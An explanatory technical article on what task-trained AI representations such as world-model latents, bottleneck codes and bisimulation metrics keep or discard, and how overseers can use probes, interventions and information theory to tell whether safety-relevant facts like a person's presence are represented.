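# What task-specific AI representations leave out, and how overseers can tell

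## Learned representations and the people who must inspect them

A learned representation, also called a latent state, is the vector of numbers that a trained AI system computes from its input. Training adjusts the system's connection weights until the system does well at some task, and those weights determine how it computes the vector. Engineers do not decide what each number should stand for. If the later parts of the system receive only this vector, a fact about the world that is missing from it cannot influence what the system does.

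An overseer is a person or monitoring program that must judge from a system's internal representations whether it is acting safely. Overseers often want to know something ordinary, such as whether a robot's internal state represents the obstacle in front of it. This can be hard to find out, partly because the fact may not have been useful to the system during training, and partly because an overseer can't tell what a vector of unlabelled numbers represents just by looking at it.

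### From a camera image to an action

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) includes a small simulated navigation task in which a ball has to get past a block in a walled area. The robot has sensors for its own position and speed, but it depends on a camera image to locate the block. The colour image is 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, most of which describe floor and wall.

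The encoder maps an observation to its representation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters. It cuts a video frame into 14-by-14-pixel patches, passes them through 12 layers that mix information between patches, and summarises the frame as one short vector.

The next component is the policy, the rule that maps a representation or an observation to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a distribution over actions, a(t) ~ π(· | h(t), g), where h(t) is everything the agent has observed and done so far and g is its task. If the agent has an encoder, the latent state z(t) replaces h(t). In the ball example, the policy outputs a push, which moves the ball. The camera then takes another image, and the loop repeats.

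A single frame does not show how fast anything in it is moving, so many encoders also use information from earlier frames. A recurrent encoder computes each new latent state from the previous latent state, the last action and the new observation. Zhu stresses that even this latent state is different from the state of the world. A block has a position in the world whether or not any number in z(t) depends on that position.

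A latent world model combines an encoder with a learned rule that predicts the next latent state from the current one and a candidate action. LeWorldModel uses such a rule and has no learned policy. To choose actions, it encodes the current frame and an image of the goal, then predicts the latent states that many candidate action sequences would lead to. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state, samples new sequences close to the best ones, and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then the search starts again from a new image.

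Predicting latent states instead of images is attractive mostly because it saves computation. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that compact predicted sequences take less computation to generate and search than full visual ones. Maes and colleagues report that their model plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained vision networks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish planning, where the system queries its world model before each action, from learning in imagination, where the model generates practice runs for a policy and may not be used after deployment. An overseer can examine a planner's predicted futures at run time, at least in latent form, but may have only the policy's own activations to examine if it was trained in imagination.

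### What the task never rewards

Training adjusts the encoder's weights to lower a numerical loss. If representing a feature doesn't change the loss, training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. The feature may still be represented as a by-product of encoding features that do affect the loss, but this isn't guaranteed. Zhu gives the limiting case of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant. Its next latent state is perfectly predictable, but the representation is useless for any decision.

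Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can match on everything that predicts reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. The risk of losing that fact is easiest to see in models such as MuZero, a planning system that learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing what it observes. The rewards and search targets it is trained on largely determine what information it keeps.

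Two scenes in the ball task differ only in where the block sits, and the same push is safe in one and hazardous in the other. If the encoder maps both images to the same latent state, any program that works only from that state and the proposed push must return the same verdict for both scenes, and so be wrong about one of them. Mootz and colleagues prove this for every monitor downstream of the encoder, however well its builders train it. A second encoder that works from the same image may still recover the block if the camera recorded it and the first encoder dropped it, but no encoder can supply a block that the observation never contained.

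Overseers ask about the features most at risk of being left out because behaviour on ordinary cases reveals little about them. When a feature affects the reward in nearly every training episode, ordinary test runs will usually show how the system handles it, so there is less need to look inside. Looking inside is most useful for features such as a hazard too rare to shift the average reward or a harm that the reward never counted. Suppose a robot learned to carry boxes quickly across an empty warehouse. Whether a person is standing in the next aisle never affected its reward, but that is probably the first thing a safety officer would want to check. Deployment can also change which features matter. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* warns that latent models can overfit to the tasks and robot bodies in their training data.

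### Entropy and mutual information

Claims about what a representation "keeps" need a unit of measurement. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies one. The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about it in bits,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads is usually right.

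Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Suppose a person flips a fair coin behind a screen, and a lamp signals the result but is wrong one time in ten. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty before the signal and 0.47 bits after it, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If the lamp were wrong half the time, it would carry no information about the coin.

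Suppose a system sees the tosses of two fair coins, a penny and a dime, and its task is to name the face of the penny. It can store only one bit. Its best code records the penny's face, which gives 1 bit of mutual information with the penny and 0 bits with the dime, and its score on the task is perfect. An overseer who has only the code can do no better than guess the dime's face, whatever method of analysis they use.

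With room for two bits, the system might record both coins or only the penny. Its score is perfect either way, so the overseer can't use the score to tell which it recorded. Large networks are closer to this two-bit case, since they usually have spare capacity. They are also harder to measure than the coin system, because researchers generally have to estimate mutual information from samples when a representation is a long vector of continuous numbers.

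### The older dispute over world models

In the 1980s AI researchers argued about whether an agent needs an internal model of the world. The established approach gave a planner a symbolic description of its surroundings, such as ON(A,B) for block A on top of block B. The planner computed a sequence of actions, and a simple executive carried them out. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, objected that constructing such plans is computationally intractable and requires an impractical amount of detail, and that unforeseen events upset the plans. They also raised a problem with the representation itself, which is that something has to connect the symbol A to one particular block on the table. Establishing which object is the right one often takes work, whether the objects are blocks, airport luggage or parked cars.

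In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued for building robots without an internal description of the world. The usual design had separate processing units that passed representations to one another. Brooks proposed using parallel components instead, each connecting perception directly to action. His mobile robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. His position is associated with the slogan "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot has less need to store information it can get by looking again.

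In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) kept representations but changed what they referred to. Their program, also called Pengi, behaves as though it were planning but has no explicit model of the world. It plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A traditional program would label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35, and each label would refer to the same bee for the whole game. Pengi uses entities such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which picks out a bee by its relation to the player and its role in what the player is doing, so it can refer to different bees at different moments. Agre and Chapman called these indexical-functional, or deictic, representations.

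The code requires little machinery. Pengi's central system consists entirely of combinational logic, circuitry whose output depends only on its present input, and it sits between a visual system and a simple motor system. A code for "the-bee-I-am-chasing" is enough to tell whether that bee is running away, but not whether it is the same bee as a minute ago. An observer with other purposes might need to know that, even though the player never did.

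Defenders of planning were not persuaded. Matthew Ginsberg attacked universal plans, which specify in advance a response to every possible situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. There are also reasons to want an explicit model even if an agent can manage without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that access to an agent's world model lets people apply formal planning methods and predict the agent's behaviour where safety is at stake. But they also say that accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn, and that a poor model limits an agent that plans with it.

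Richens and colleagues think results have largely supported Brooks on the narrower question of task performance, since agents with no explicit world model now generalise across many tasks. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a text instruction and output movements, are one current example. Zhu notes that VLAs such as OpenVLA learn actions directly from demonstrations and do not explicitly model how their surroundings respond.

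Such a system may still have learned a model of its environment, even though it has no explicit one. Richens and colleagues prove that, in fully observed environments with finitely many states, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy of any agent that succeeds often enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The algorithm offers the agent choices between goals and infers the model from its actions. This result shows that the policy's behaviour contains information about the environment, but it does not locate a model in the agent's activations, where an overseer with a monitoring tool would look.

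### Present, readable, used

Asking whether a robot "knows about" the block can mean asking whether its representation contains the block's position, whether anyone can read that position out of the representation, or whether the robot acts on it. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another.

Whether the latent state contains information about the block's position depends on the mutual information between the two, not on the inspector's skill. If the latent state is the same wherever the block sits, the mutual information is zero and no inspection can recover the position. Otherwise, the remaining difficulty is extracting the information.

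The simplest tool for inspecting a learned representation is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a system's activations that a researcher fits to predict a named feature without changing the system itself. Researchers call a feature decodable when a probe can recover it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People can look through this dictionary without having named a feature beforehand.

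A representation can fully encode a feature that a linear probe can't detect. In the dime example, suppose a representation has two units. The first holds a random bit. The second holds 1 when the first unit and the dime disagree, and 0 when they agree. Together the two units determine the dime's state, but neither carries any information about it alone, and no weighted sum of them separates heads from tails in all four cases. A probe may therefore fail only because of how the feature is encoded.

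Even when a probe can decode a feature, the system may not use it. An encoder might represent the colour of the walls because colour helps predict the next frame, even though it has no effect on the policy's actions. To test whether a feature is used, a researcher has to alter it inside the representation and see whether the action changes. Behaviour can also show that information is present without a probe. If a policy receives only the latent state, and moving only the block changes the action it selects, then the latent state must differ between the two scenes, even if nobody has yet found where.

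Wang and colleagues therefore include interventions, along with probes and measures of hazard recall, in the minimum evidence they want about a world model's internal state. They add that such evidence can locate a defect without establishing that the defect affects a decision. Evidence that a representation is accurate has the same limit, since a robot could still drive into a block whose position can be decoded perfectly from the robot's latent state.

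## How training for a task decides what is kept

Researchers have worked out which facts an encoder keeps under some training objectives. An information bottleneck penalizes the encoder for every bit it keeps. Bisimulation merges situations that lead to the same rewards, and value equivalence requires only that a world model predict returns correctly.

A delivery robot can serve as an example throughout this section. Its path is clear with probability 1/2, blocked by a box with probability 1/4, and blocked by a person with probability 1/4. Its task is to go when the path is clear and to brake otherwise. X is the scene, Y is the correct action, and Z is the robot's representation. The scene has an entropy of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, and the correct action has an entropy of 1 bit.

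A code that records only "clear" or "blocked" keeps 1 of the 1.5 bits and still allows a perfect score on the task. The missing half bit distinguishes a box from a person. An overseer who reads "clear" can rule out a person, but one who reads "blocked" has to guess between the two and will be wrong half the time.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. In the form that Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use in *Observations Meet Actions*, training looks for the encoder that minimises

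β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The first term adds β to the score for each bit that the representation carries about the input, and the second lowers the score for each bit about the target. Some writers attach β to the second term instead, so that a large value means less compression. Four possible codes for the robot compare as follows, with lower scores better.

| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1.2 |
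|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear / box / person | 1.5 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Clear / blocked | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Person / no person | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Same code for every scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty per bit is between 0 and 1, the best of these codes is "clear / blocked". Above 1, the penalty for a bit exceeds any benefit it can bring, so the best code is a constant. The "person / no person" code, which a safety officer might ask for first, is never the best.

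No cleverer code could do better than "clear / blocked" at prices between 0 and 1. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing cannot create information. If Z depends on Y only through X, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X) and I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

The score is at least −(1 − β) I(Z;Y) by the second inequality, and I(Z;Y) is at most 1 bit here by the first. The score therefore can't be lower than −(1 − β), and "clear / blocked" reaches that value.

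The same inequality limits an overseer, because any reading W they compute from Z satisfies I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z). They cannot recover the half bit from "clear / blocked", just as no one could recover the dime from a code for the penny.

A representation is task-sufficient if it keeps everything needed to do the training task as well as the full input allows. In information terms, the usual condition is I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The three-way code and the two-way code both meet it. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in the review *To Compress or Not to Compress*, describe a minimal sufficient statistic as the one that groups inputs into as few classes as possible without losing information about the target. For the robot that is "clear / blocked". They also give a way to split up what a representation carries, which they credit to Federici and colleagues:

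I(X;Z) = I(X;Z | Y) + I(Z;Y).

The last term is predictive information. The term before it is the information Z contains about the input beyond the target, known as superfluous information. For the three-way code, the sum is 1.5 = 0.5 + 1, and the superfluous half bit is what distinguishes a person from a box.

Gu and colleagues define a similar standard for control. A code is good enough, in their weaker sense, if some policy that uses it achieves as high a return as the best policy with full knowledge of the hidden conditions. They call any remaining uncertainty "harmless" when this holds, but this means only that the uncertainty doesn't lower the return, which may not include every harm.

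The bottleneck also doesn't account for the severity of a mistake. Mutual information is an average over scenes. A hazard that occurs in one scene out of a thousand has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so even if a designer includes it in Y, an encoder that ignores it loses at most 0.011 bits of mutual information with Y, whether the hazard is a puddle or a child.

Engineers cannot compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so they train on a bound. In the usual variational version, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number, and the system passes on a random draw from that distribution. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as this distribution moves away from a fixed one with mean 0 and spread 1. To convey anything about the input, the encoder has to shift the mean or narrow the spread, and either change raises the penalty. A latent number that keeps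 the fixed distribution for every input adds no penalty and carries no information about the input.

Many systems have no such penalty in their loss. At β = 0 the three-way and two-way codes tie, as the two possible codes did for the coin system with room for two bits. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby hypothesised in 2017 that ordinary training compresses anyway: the network fits the data in a short first phase, then spends much longer discarding information irrelevant to the target. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun call the later results inconsistent. One group found that networks with more compressed final layers generalised better, while Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that deep linear networks can generalise without compressing. An overseer therefore can't assume that a network without a bottleneck has either dropped or kept information about the person.

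### What compression buys

Designers accept the loss of information because they expect compressed policies to cope better with conditions not met in training. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) argued for this in *Robust Predictable Control* with the example of a lane-keeping system. Its camera supplies millions of bits, but the system needs only a few bits about the car's orientation in the lane. If an agent ignores 99.9 per cent of its input, randomly corrupting one bit is unlikely to change what it does.

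Robust predictable control (RPC) subtracts an information penalty from the reward at every step. The penalty grows with how much more probable the new latent state is under the encoder, which has the new observation, than under a latent model that has only the previous latent state and action. A well-predicted observation therefore adds almost no penalty. The agent can reduce the penalty by learning a more predictable code and by steering towards situations that are easier to predict.

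The second way changed how the agents drove. In one simulated road task, compressed policies overtook fewer cars than uncompressed ones, and in another they left a larger gap to the car ahead. The compressed policy used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back. This is some evidence for compression on safety grounds, since the policies that used less information also drove more cautiously.

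On a simulated walking task with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network earned 1,978, and two simpler bottleneck methods earned around 530. These figures compare compression methods at the same budget, so they don't show whether compressing is better than not compressing. In other experiments from the same work, Eysenbach and colleagues made a simulated four-legged robot heavier or its contact with the ground more slippery, and compressed policies kept more of their return than an uncompressed one. When an adversary disturbed the robot's motion, the robot ended up on its back under policies that used 3 bits or more and stayed upright under policies that used fewer.

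On a running task, the uncompressed policy used all 50 of its latent numbers, a policy with a budget of 10 bits used 10, and a policy with 0.3 bits used 2. An overseer would have less to examine in the last policy, but could also learn less from it. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main drawback of using few bits is lower reward on the training task, which they think is probably unavoidable.

Gu and colleagues tested newer methods in 2025 under a stricter protocol. They scaled hidden physical properties, mostly the mass of some body parts, by a factor of 0.75 to 2.0 in training and 0.5 to 2.5 in testing. Their method, BCPO, uses a bottleneck to compress the last ten steps of experience into a code that keeps what identifies the hidden factor. The policy receives this code and the uncompressed current state. The most direct comparison is with ObsAug, which gives the policy the same ten steps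 without a bottleneck. The table lists average returns over five training runs.

| Task | Numbers in the state | BCPO (compressed history) | ObsAug (uncompressed history) | Best of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,763 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,832 |
| Ant | 105 | 1,965 | 102 | 1,741 |
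| Humanoid | 348 | 2,106 | 698 | 2,080 |

By these returns, BCPO is best on three of the six tasks, though Gu and colleagues write that it dominates five, and its lead on Humanoid is much smaller than the variation between runs. The uncompressed history did better on the three tasks at the top of the table. It did far worse on Ant and Humanoid, where ten steps of history add more than a thousand numbers to the policy's input. Compression seems to help when there is a lot of input to discard and to hurt performance when there isn't.

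The timing of compression also matters. Gu and colleagues got their best results by starting with a low compression weight, β, and raising it during training. Keeping β low throughout limited the final return, while keeping it high slowed early learning. An encoder trained with a rising β can therefore hold a feature halfway through training and lose it by the end, so findings from an intermediate version may not apply to the deployed one.

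### Bisimulation

The bottleneck needs a target Y, but in reinforcement learning the robot receives only a reward after it acts, not the correct action for each scene. Bisimulation instead uses rewards and the states that actions lead to to decide which differences matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

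Exact equality is too brittle for learned estimates, so researchers use a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows as they come to differ. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1 as

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { (1 − c) |R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c W₁(d)(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a)) }.

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(·|s,a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution over next states into the other. That distance is measured with d itself, so the definition is recursive. Applying the formula repeatedly leads to the same answer from any initial distances.

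Suppose the delivery robot makes one decision, gets a reward of 1 for the right action or 0 for the wrong one, and the episode ends. "Clear" and "box" give opposite rewards for each action, so the distance between them is 1 − c. "Box" and "person" give the same reward as each other whether the robot brakes or goes, so the distance between them is 0. An encoder that follows this distance merges "box" and "person", just as the bottleneck did.

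But people move, which can change the distance. Suppose a robot that brakes gets a second decision, and that by then a person has stepped aside half the time while a box has stayed put. At the second decision, "clear" and "blocked" are 1 − c apart. Braking always leads from "box" to "blocked", but it leads from "person" to "clear" or "blocked" with probability 1/2 each, so the Wasserstein term is (1 − c)/2. The distance between box and person is now c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 when c is 0.5. This gives the encoder a reason to separate the two by how likely each is to leave, so a rolling cart that moved away as often as the person would get the same code as the person.

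A designer can also create the distinction directly through the reward. If driving into a box earned 0.5 and driving into a person earned 0, the two states would be at least (1 − c)/2 apart, even for a robot that always braked for both. This is because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including ones that a sensible policy would never take.

### How rare rewards make states collapse

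Taking that maximum is impractical when a robot has a continuous range of possible movements. In 2020 Castro proposed a version that follows a single policy π:

d_π(s, s′) = |r_π(s) − r_π(s′)| + γ W₁(d_π)(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|s′)).

In this formula, r_π(s) is the average reward in state s when π chooses the action, P_π gives the resulting next states, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. A state's value is the expected total discounted reward from following π from that state. The distance between two states is at least the difference in their values, so merging states that are close together adds little error to predictions of value. The algorithm Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match this formula.

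Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong showed how it can fail. Let Δ be the largest difference in average reward between any two states, and D the largest distance. The Wasserstein term cannot exceed D, so D ≤ Δ + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ Δ / (1 − γ).

If all states currently give the same reward, Δ is 0 and so is every distance. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it reaches one shelf in a large warehouse. Until it finds the shelf, every state it has visited has reward 0. With γ = 0.9, each update shrinks the largest distance by at least a tenth, and after 50 updates it is below 1 per cent of its starting value. The encoder learns to give the whole warehouse the same code, and the policy has to use that code to find the shelf. In the version with a maximum over all actions, equal rewards under one policy are not enough to make every distance 0.

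Δ can also be 0 when rewards are common. A delivery robot that always chose correctly would earn 1 in every scene, so all its distances would be zero, including the one between "clear" and "blocked", which it must tell apart to keep choosing correctly. This is because the distance measures differences in how well the policy does in each state, not in which actions it takes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify this weakness in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In their small example, a policy chooses between different actions in two states but earns an average reward of 1/2 in both, and the older metric gives a distance of 0 between them. Their revision compares rewards action by action before averaging, and trains on individual pairs of state and action. For the delivery robot, one recorded mistake could be enough to separate a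 clear path from a blocked one, since going earns 1 on a clear path and 0 in front of a box. But going also earns 0 in front of a person, so the revision would not separate the box from the person even if a mistake with each were recorded.

In 2021, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found a second problem with DBC. They modified a pole-balancing task so that the agent earned reward only within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC performed badly, and this time its latent vectors grew without limit instead of shrinking together, because nothing bounded the latent space. A standard algorithm without bisimulation solved the task from clean input but failed when the input included irrelevant noise.

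To fix this, they capped the size of the latent vectors, gave the agent a bonus for reaching states that its model predicted poorly, and trained the encoder so that a small network could infer the action taken between two successive latent states. The cap and the bonus together solved the pole task even with the noise. On a hill-climbing task with very sparse rewards, scores stayed near zero for every method without the bonus.

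None of these repairs requires the representation to distinguish a person from a box. Working out whether the robot braked or went requires knowing only how it moved, not what was in front of it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that removing distractions can also remove information that seems unrelated to the task, "potentially leading to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios", and they mention mission-critical systems in particular. Their warning applies even when the method works as intended, not only when the representation collapses.

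*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse under sparse rewards, which was still a problem in 2026. It replaces the observed reward in the bisimulation distance with a random draw from a predicted reward distribution, and keeps the spread of that distribution above a fixed minimum. Two draws will usually differ even where the true reward is zero everywhere. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected distance across such a region stays positive, which stops the representation from shrinking to a point. But the extra distance comes from uncertainty about reward, so it does not specifically train the encoder to separate a person from a box. The paper's stated aim is still to retain only task-relevant information.

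### Value equivalence and MuZero

Designers of a latent world model have to decide which of its predictions must be right. A conventional answer is the next observation. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, ask for much less. Let v_π(s) be the value of state s under policy π in the real environment, and ṽ_π(s) its value according to the model. The model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

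ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every policy π in Π and every state s.

An earlier definition required the model to match the environment on a one-step calculation, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with each function in a chosen set used as the value function. If the set included all functions, only a perfect copy of the environment met the definition. The newer definition generally allows many models even when Π contains every policy, which Grimm and colleagues consider an advantage because some of those models may be easier to learn.

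They also prove that the model can behave arbitrarily wherever its behaviour doesn't affect value. Suppose the delivery robot faces a series of decisions, each obstacle stays where it is, and every policy in Π treats boxes and people alike. A model could then predict that whenever the robot brakes, each box turns into a person and each person into a box, and all its values would still be correct. An overseer who looked for people in its predicted futures would find them in the wrong places.

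If Π includes every deterministic policy, the best policy according to the model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee. Suppose Π contains only policies that brake for obstacles. The model's prediction for driving at a person doesn't affect the value of any of these policies, so the model could assign that action a large reward and still be value equivalent for Π. A planner that searched over all actions might then choose to drive at the person.

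The game-playing system MuZero comes close to this scheme in practice. In training, it encodes a real state, then applies a sequence of recorded actions inside its latent model for several steps. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real reward, the predicted value with an estimate based on later rewards and search, and the predicted move probabilities with those produced by the search. The loss never compares a latent state with an image. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss also lowers a bound on the error in value equivalence. They used this connection to modify MuZero, which brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

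In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero gets to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a simulated lunar landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all without randomness in the environment. They then gave the learned models sequences of actions and compared the total reward the models predicted with the total those actions earned in the real environment.

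The models MuZero learned were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies well, and they became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that collected the training data. This limited how much the agents could improve by planning. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors because it favours actions to which the learned policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. He et al. suggest that the model may serve mainly as a richer way of representing values and policies, with only a limited role in finding better ones.

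That protection works for the agent's own choices, but an overseer often wants to ask about others, such as what would happen if the robot did not brake. If the robot is well trained, there is very little data on that policy.

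## Representations centred on the robot's own body

The delivery robot's code merged a box and a person because the robot had to brake for both. Training can merge places for the same reason. If a robot should brake for a person 3 metres ahead anywhere in the building, the code it uses to decide when to brake does not need to include the robot's location.

A body-relative, or egocentric, code gives positions relative to the agent's body or sensors. A world-centred, or allocentric, code gives them in a frame, such as a floor plan, that does not depend on where the agent is. A camera mounted on a robot shows the scene from the robot's position, so a system that needs world-centred positions has to compute them.

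### Changing the frame

Suppose a floor plan gives positions in metres, with x running east and y running north. A robot is at (x_r, y_r), and its heading θ is the angle it faces, measured anticlockwise from east. To find where a person at (x_p, y_p) is relative to the robot, subtract the robot's position, then rotate the result to line up with the robot's heading:

ahead = (x_p − x_r) cos θ + (y_p − y_r) sin θ

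left = −(x_p − x_r) sin θ + (y_p − y_r) cos θ

A negative value of "left" means that the person is to the right. Two different situations can give the same result.

| Robot | Heading | Person | After subtracting | After rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | East (0°) | (5, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 ahead, 0 left |
| (7, 4) | North (90°) | (7, 7) | (0, 3) | 3 ahead, 0 left |

In both cases the code is "3 metres ahead", which is enough to decide whether to brake. But suppose the floor plan also marks a loading bay, from 6 to 8 on both axes, where nobody may stand while forklifts are working. The person at (7, 7) is inside the bay and the person at (5, 1) is not. An overseer who has only "3 metres ahead" can't tell whether the person is in the bay.

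The loss can be measured in bits. Suppose a warehouse has 100 by 100 one-metre squares, and the robot is equally likely to be on any square and to face any of the four compass directions. Before reading the code, an overseer has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, of uncertainty about which square the person is on. Reading "3 metres ahead" does not reduce this uncertainty, apart from small effects near the walls.

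The conversion is reversible if the representation also keeps the robot's pose, meaning its position and heading:

x_p = x_r + ahead · cos θ − left · sin θ

y_p = y_r + ahead · sin θ + left · cos θ

For the robot at (7, 4) facing north, this gives (7, 7) again. The pose is only three numbers, but they have to be accurate. If the heading is wrong by 5 degrees, the calculated position of a person 3 metres away is off by 26 centimetres, and that of a person 20 metres away by 1.7 metres. Pose errors don't affect the braking decision, which never uses the pose.

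An overseer could also do without the robot's pose if the code gave the edges of the loading bay relative to the robot. Subtracting the robot's position and rotating to match its heading don't change the distances between objects, so a body-relative code that includes both a person and a forklift still shows how close the person is to the forklift. It doesn't show where they are relative to anything outside the code, such as a line on a floor plan that the robot doesn't detect.

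### What a body-relative code saves

A robot that uses a body-relative code to decide when to brake can learn one rule and apply it everywhere. The warehouse above has 40,000 combinations of square and heading, and a robot with a world-centred code might have to learn from examples that nearly all of them call for the same response to a person 3 metres ahead. The deictic labels in Pengi, the video-game program from the 1980s, had a similar advantage, since "the-bee-I-am-chasing" could refer to any bee.

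The saving is smaller when the robot has to remember things it can no longer see. If the robot at (2, 1) turns left to face north, the person at (5, 1) is now 3 metres to its right, although the person hasn't moved. A body-relative memory has to update every remembered object each time the robot moves, and errors in measuring the robot's own motion build up. In a world-centred memory, the person stays at (5, 1) and only the robot's pose changes.

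Whether training preserves the robot's pose depends on the task. Braking does not require it. Pose is useful for delivering boxes to particular shelves, but the robot could instead encode the direction and distance of the next shelf. An overseer could not use that code to locate the robot on the floor plan without knowing which shelf it referred to and which way the robot was facing.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

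Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, asked whether an agent would build a map if training rewarded it only for reaching a goal. Their simulated agent moved through 3D scans of real houses. It could go forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal.

The agent had no camera or touch sensor. At each step it received the goal's position and its own position and heading, all measured relative to its starting position and heading. This frame stays fixed as the agent moves, but it is different in every episode. To lay the agent's memory over a floor plan, an overseer would need to know the agent's starting pose. The simulator also supplied the agent's position without error, which a real robot's motion sensors can't do.

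The agent reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses it had never entered. Its path efficiency was 62.9 per cent. This measure divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path and counts failures as zero. In earlier work, an agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, had 94.0 per cent success and 83.0 per cent efficiency. A hand-written method that follows walls reached only 46 per cent efficiency, even with an oracle supplying the correct turn at each wall.

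The blind agent's recurrent network had a memory of 3,072 numbers. When Wijmans and colleagues limited this memory to the current step, the agent's success fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving until the memory could cover about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travelled 89 metres on average.

A linear probe of the agent's memory detected, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, against 50 per cent for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent. The agent received no direct signal of collisions, but it could infer one when it tried to go forward and its position changed less than usual.

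Wijmans and colleagues looked for a map in the agent's final memory by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from it. The plan showed the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, measured as the area common to both divided by the area covered by either. The average overlap was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when they decoded the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths. Training had therefore added information about the layout that the decoder could use.

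Some of the detail in these drawings comes from the decoder. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent couldn't have sensed that second wall without touching it. The decoder had learned from other houses that corridors are common, and Wijmans and colleagues say that such knowledge of typical layouts is necessary for predicting places the agent never visited. An overseer using such a decoder could mistake its guesses for the agent's information.

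### The memory transplant and the missing detours

Even if a decoder can extract information from an agent's memory, that memory may be of no use for navigation. To test this, Wijmans and colleagues had one agent travel from start to goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent with the same start and goal. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but it had never been in the test house.

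Path efficiency rose from 62.9 per cent for the first agent to 85.0 per cent for the second. Not all of this gain came from the copied memory. For example, the test left out the 5 per cent of episodes in which the first agent had failed, which raised the average. In a fairer comparison, second agents given the trained memory scored 13 points higher than those that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network. The trained memory was equally useful for the return journey from goal to start, which suggests that it did not just store a sequence of moves.

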